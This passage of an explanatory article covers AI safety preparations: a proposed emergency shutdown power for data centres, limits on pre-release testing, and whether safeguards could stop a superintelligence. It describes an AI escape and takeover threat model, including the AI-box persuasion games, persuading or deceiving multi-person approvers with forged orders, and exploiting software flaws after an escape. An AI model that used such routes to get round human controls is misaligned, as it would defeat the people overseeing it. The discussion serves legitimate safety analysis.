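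A shutdown power has its own dangers. One building may run both a hospital's records and a bank's payments, so a mistaken order could do serious harm. A government could abuse the power, and a hacker who gained control of the off switch could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. The court challenge protects against abuse but could delay a shutdown by hours in an emergency, unless the order takes effect while the judges consider it. Two-person controls at the site would make hacking harder.

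The government's alternative depends partly on the AI Security Institute's ability to detect dangers early. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and given it only to vetted American organisations. If the institute can't test the latest models, it will have less warning, which makes an emergency power more useful. The proposal seems a worthwhile, if modest, addition to Britain's defences, provided ministers don't treat it as a substitute for cooperation with other countries.

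### Could any preparation stop a far more capable opponent?

Some people think all of this is futile against a superintelligence, a view best known from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An amateur playing a chess champion can't predict the decisive move but can be fairly sure of losing. Similarly, people could block every attack they thought of and still lose to one they didn't. Years before the book, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let it out. If a human could do that, a superintelligence presumably could too.

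Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Even the best chess program can't move a bishop like a rook, and it would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and pawns.

Encryption can limit what even a superintelligence can do. A common kind of key is one of 2^256 possibilities. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one, and greater intelligence would not reduce the number of possibilities. But this limit applies only to trying keys one by one. A superintelligence might discover a mathematical shortcut, find a mistake in the software, or persuade somebody to hand over the key.

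Gruetzemacher describes Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach as closing the routes that are sure to work, so that the system has to rely on ones that might fail or expose it. For example, if five people must all agree before a power station's controls can be bypassed, and the system has a 50 percent chance of persuading each of them, it has about a 3 percent chance of persuading all five. Anyone who refuses can raise the alarm. But if it has a 90 percent chance with each person, it succeeds 59 percent of the time, and nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The chances also aren't independent, because one forged order from a trusted superior could fool all five.

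The reply therefore counters the claim that intelligence alone makes a system unstoppable, but it doesn't show that people can build good enough defences in time. People know all the rules of chess, but not every physical effect or human weakness that a far more capable opponent could exploit, and a safeguard on one route doesn't help if another is open.

Physical limits help people most just after an escape, when the system still needs chips, electricity and repairs that people can withhold. Even a brilliant plan would take time to carry out with other people's computers and no factories. If the system had years to acquire its own power stations and robots, physical limits would still constrain it, but people would have far fewer ways to exploit them.
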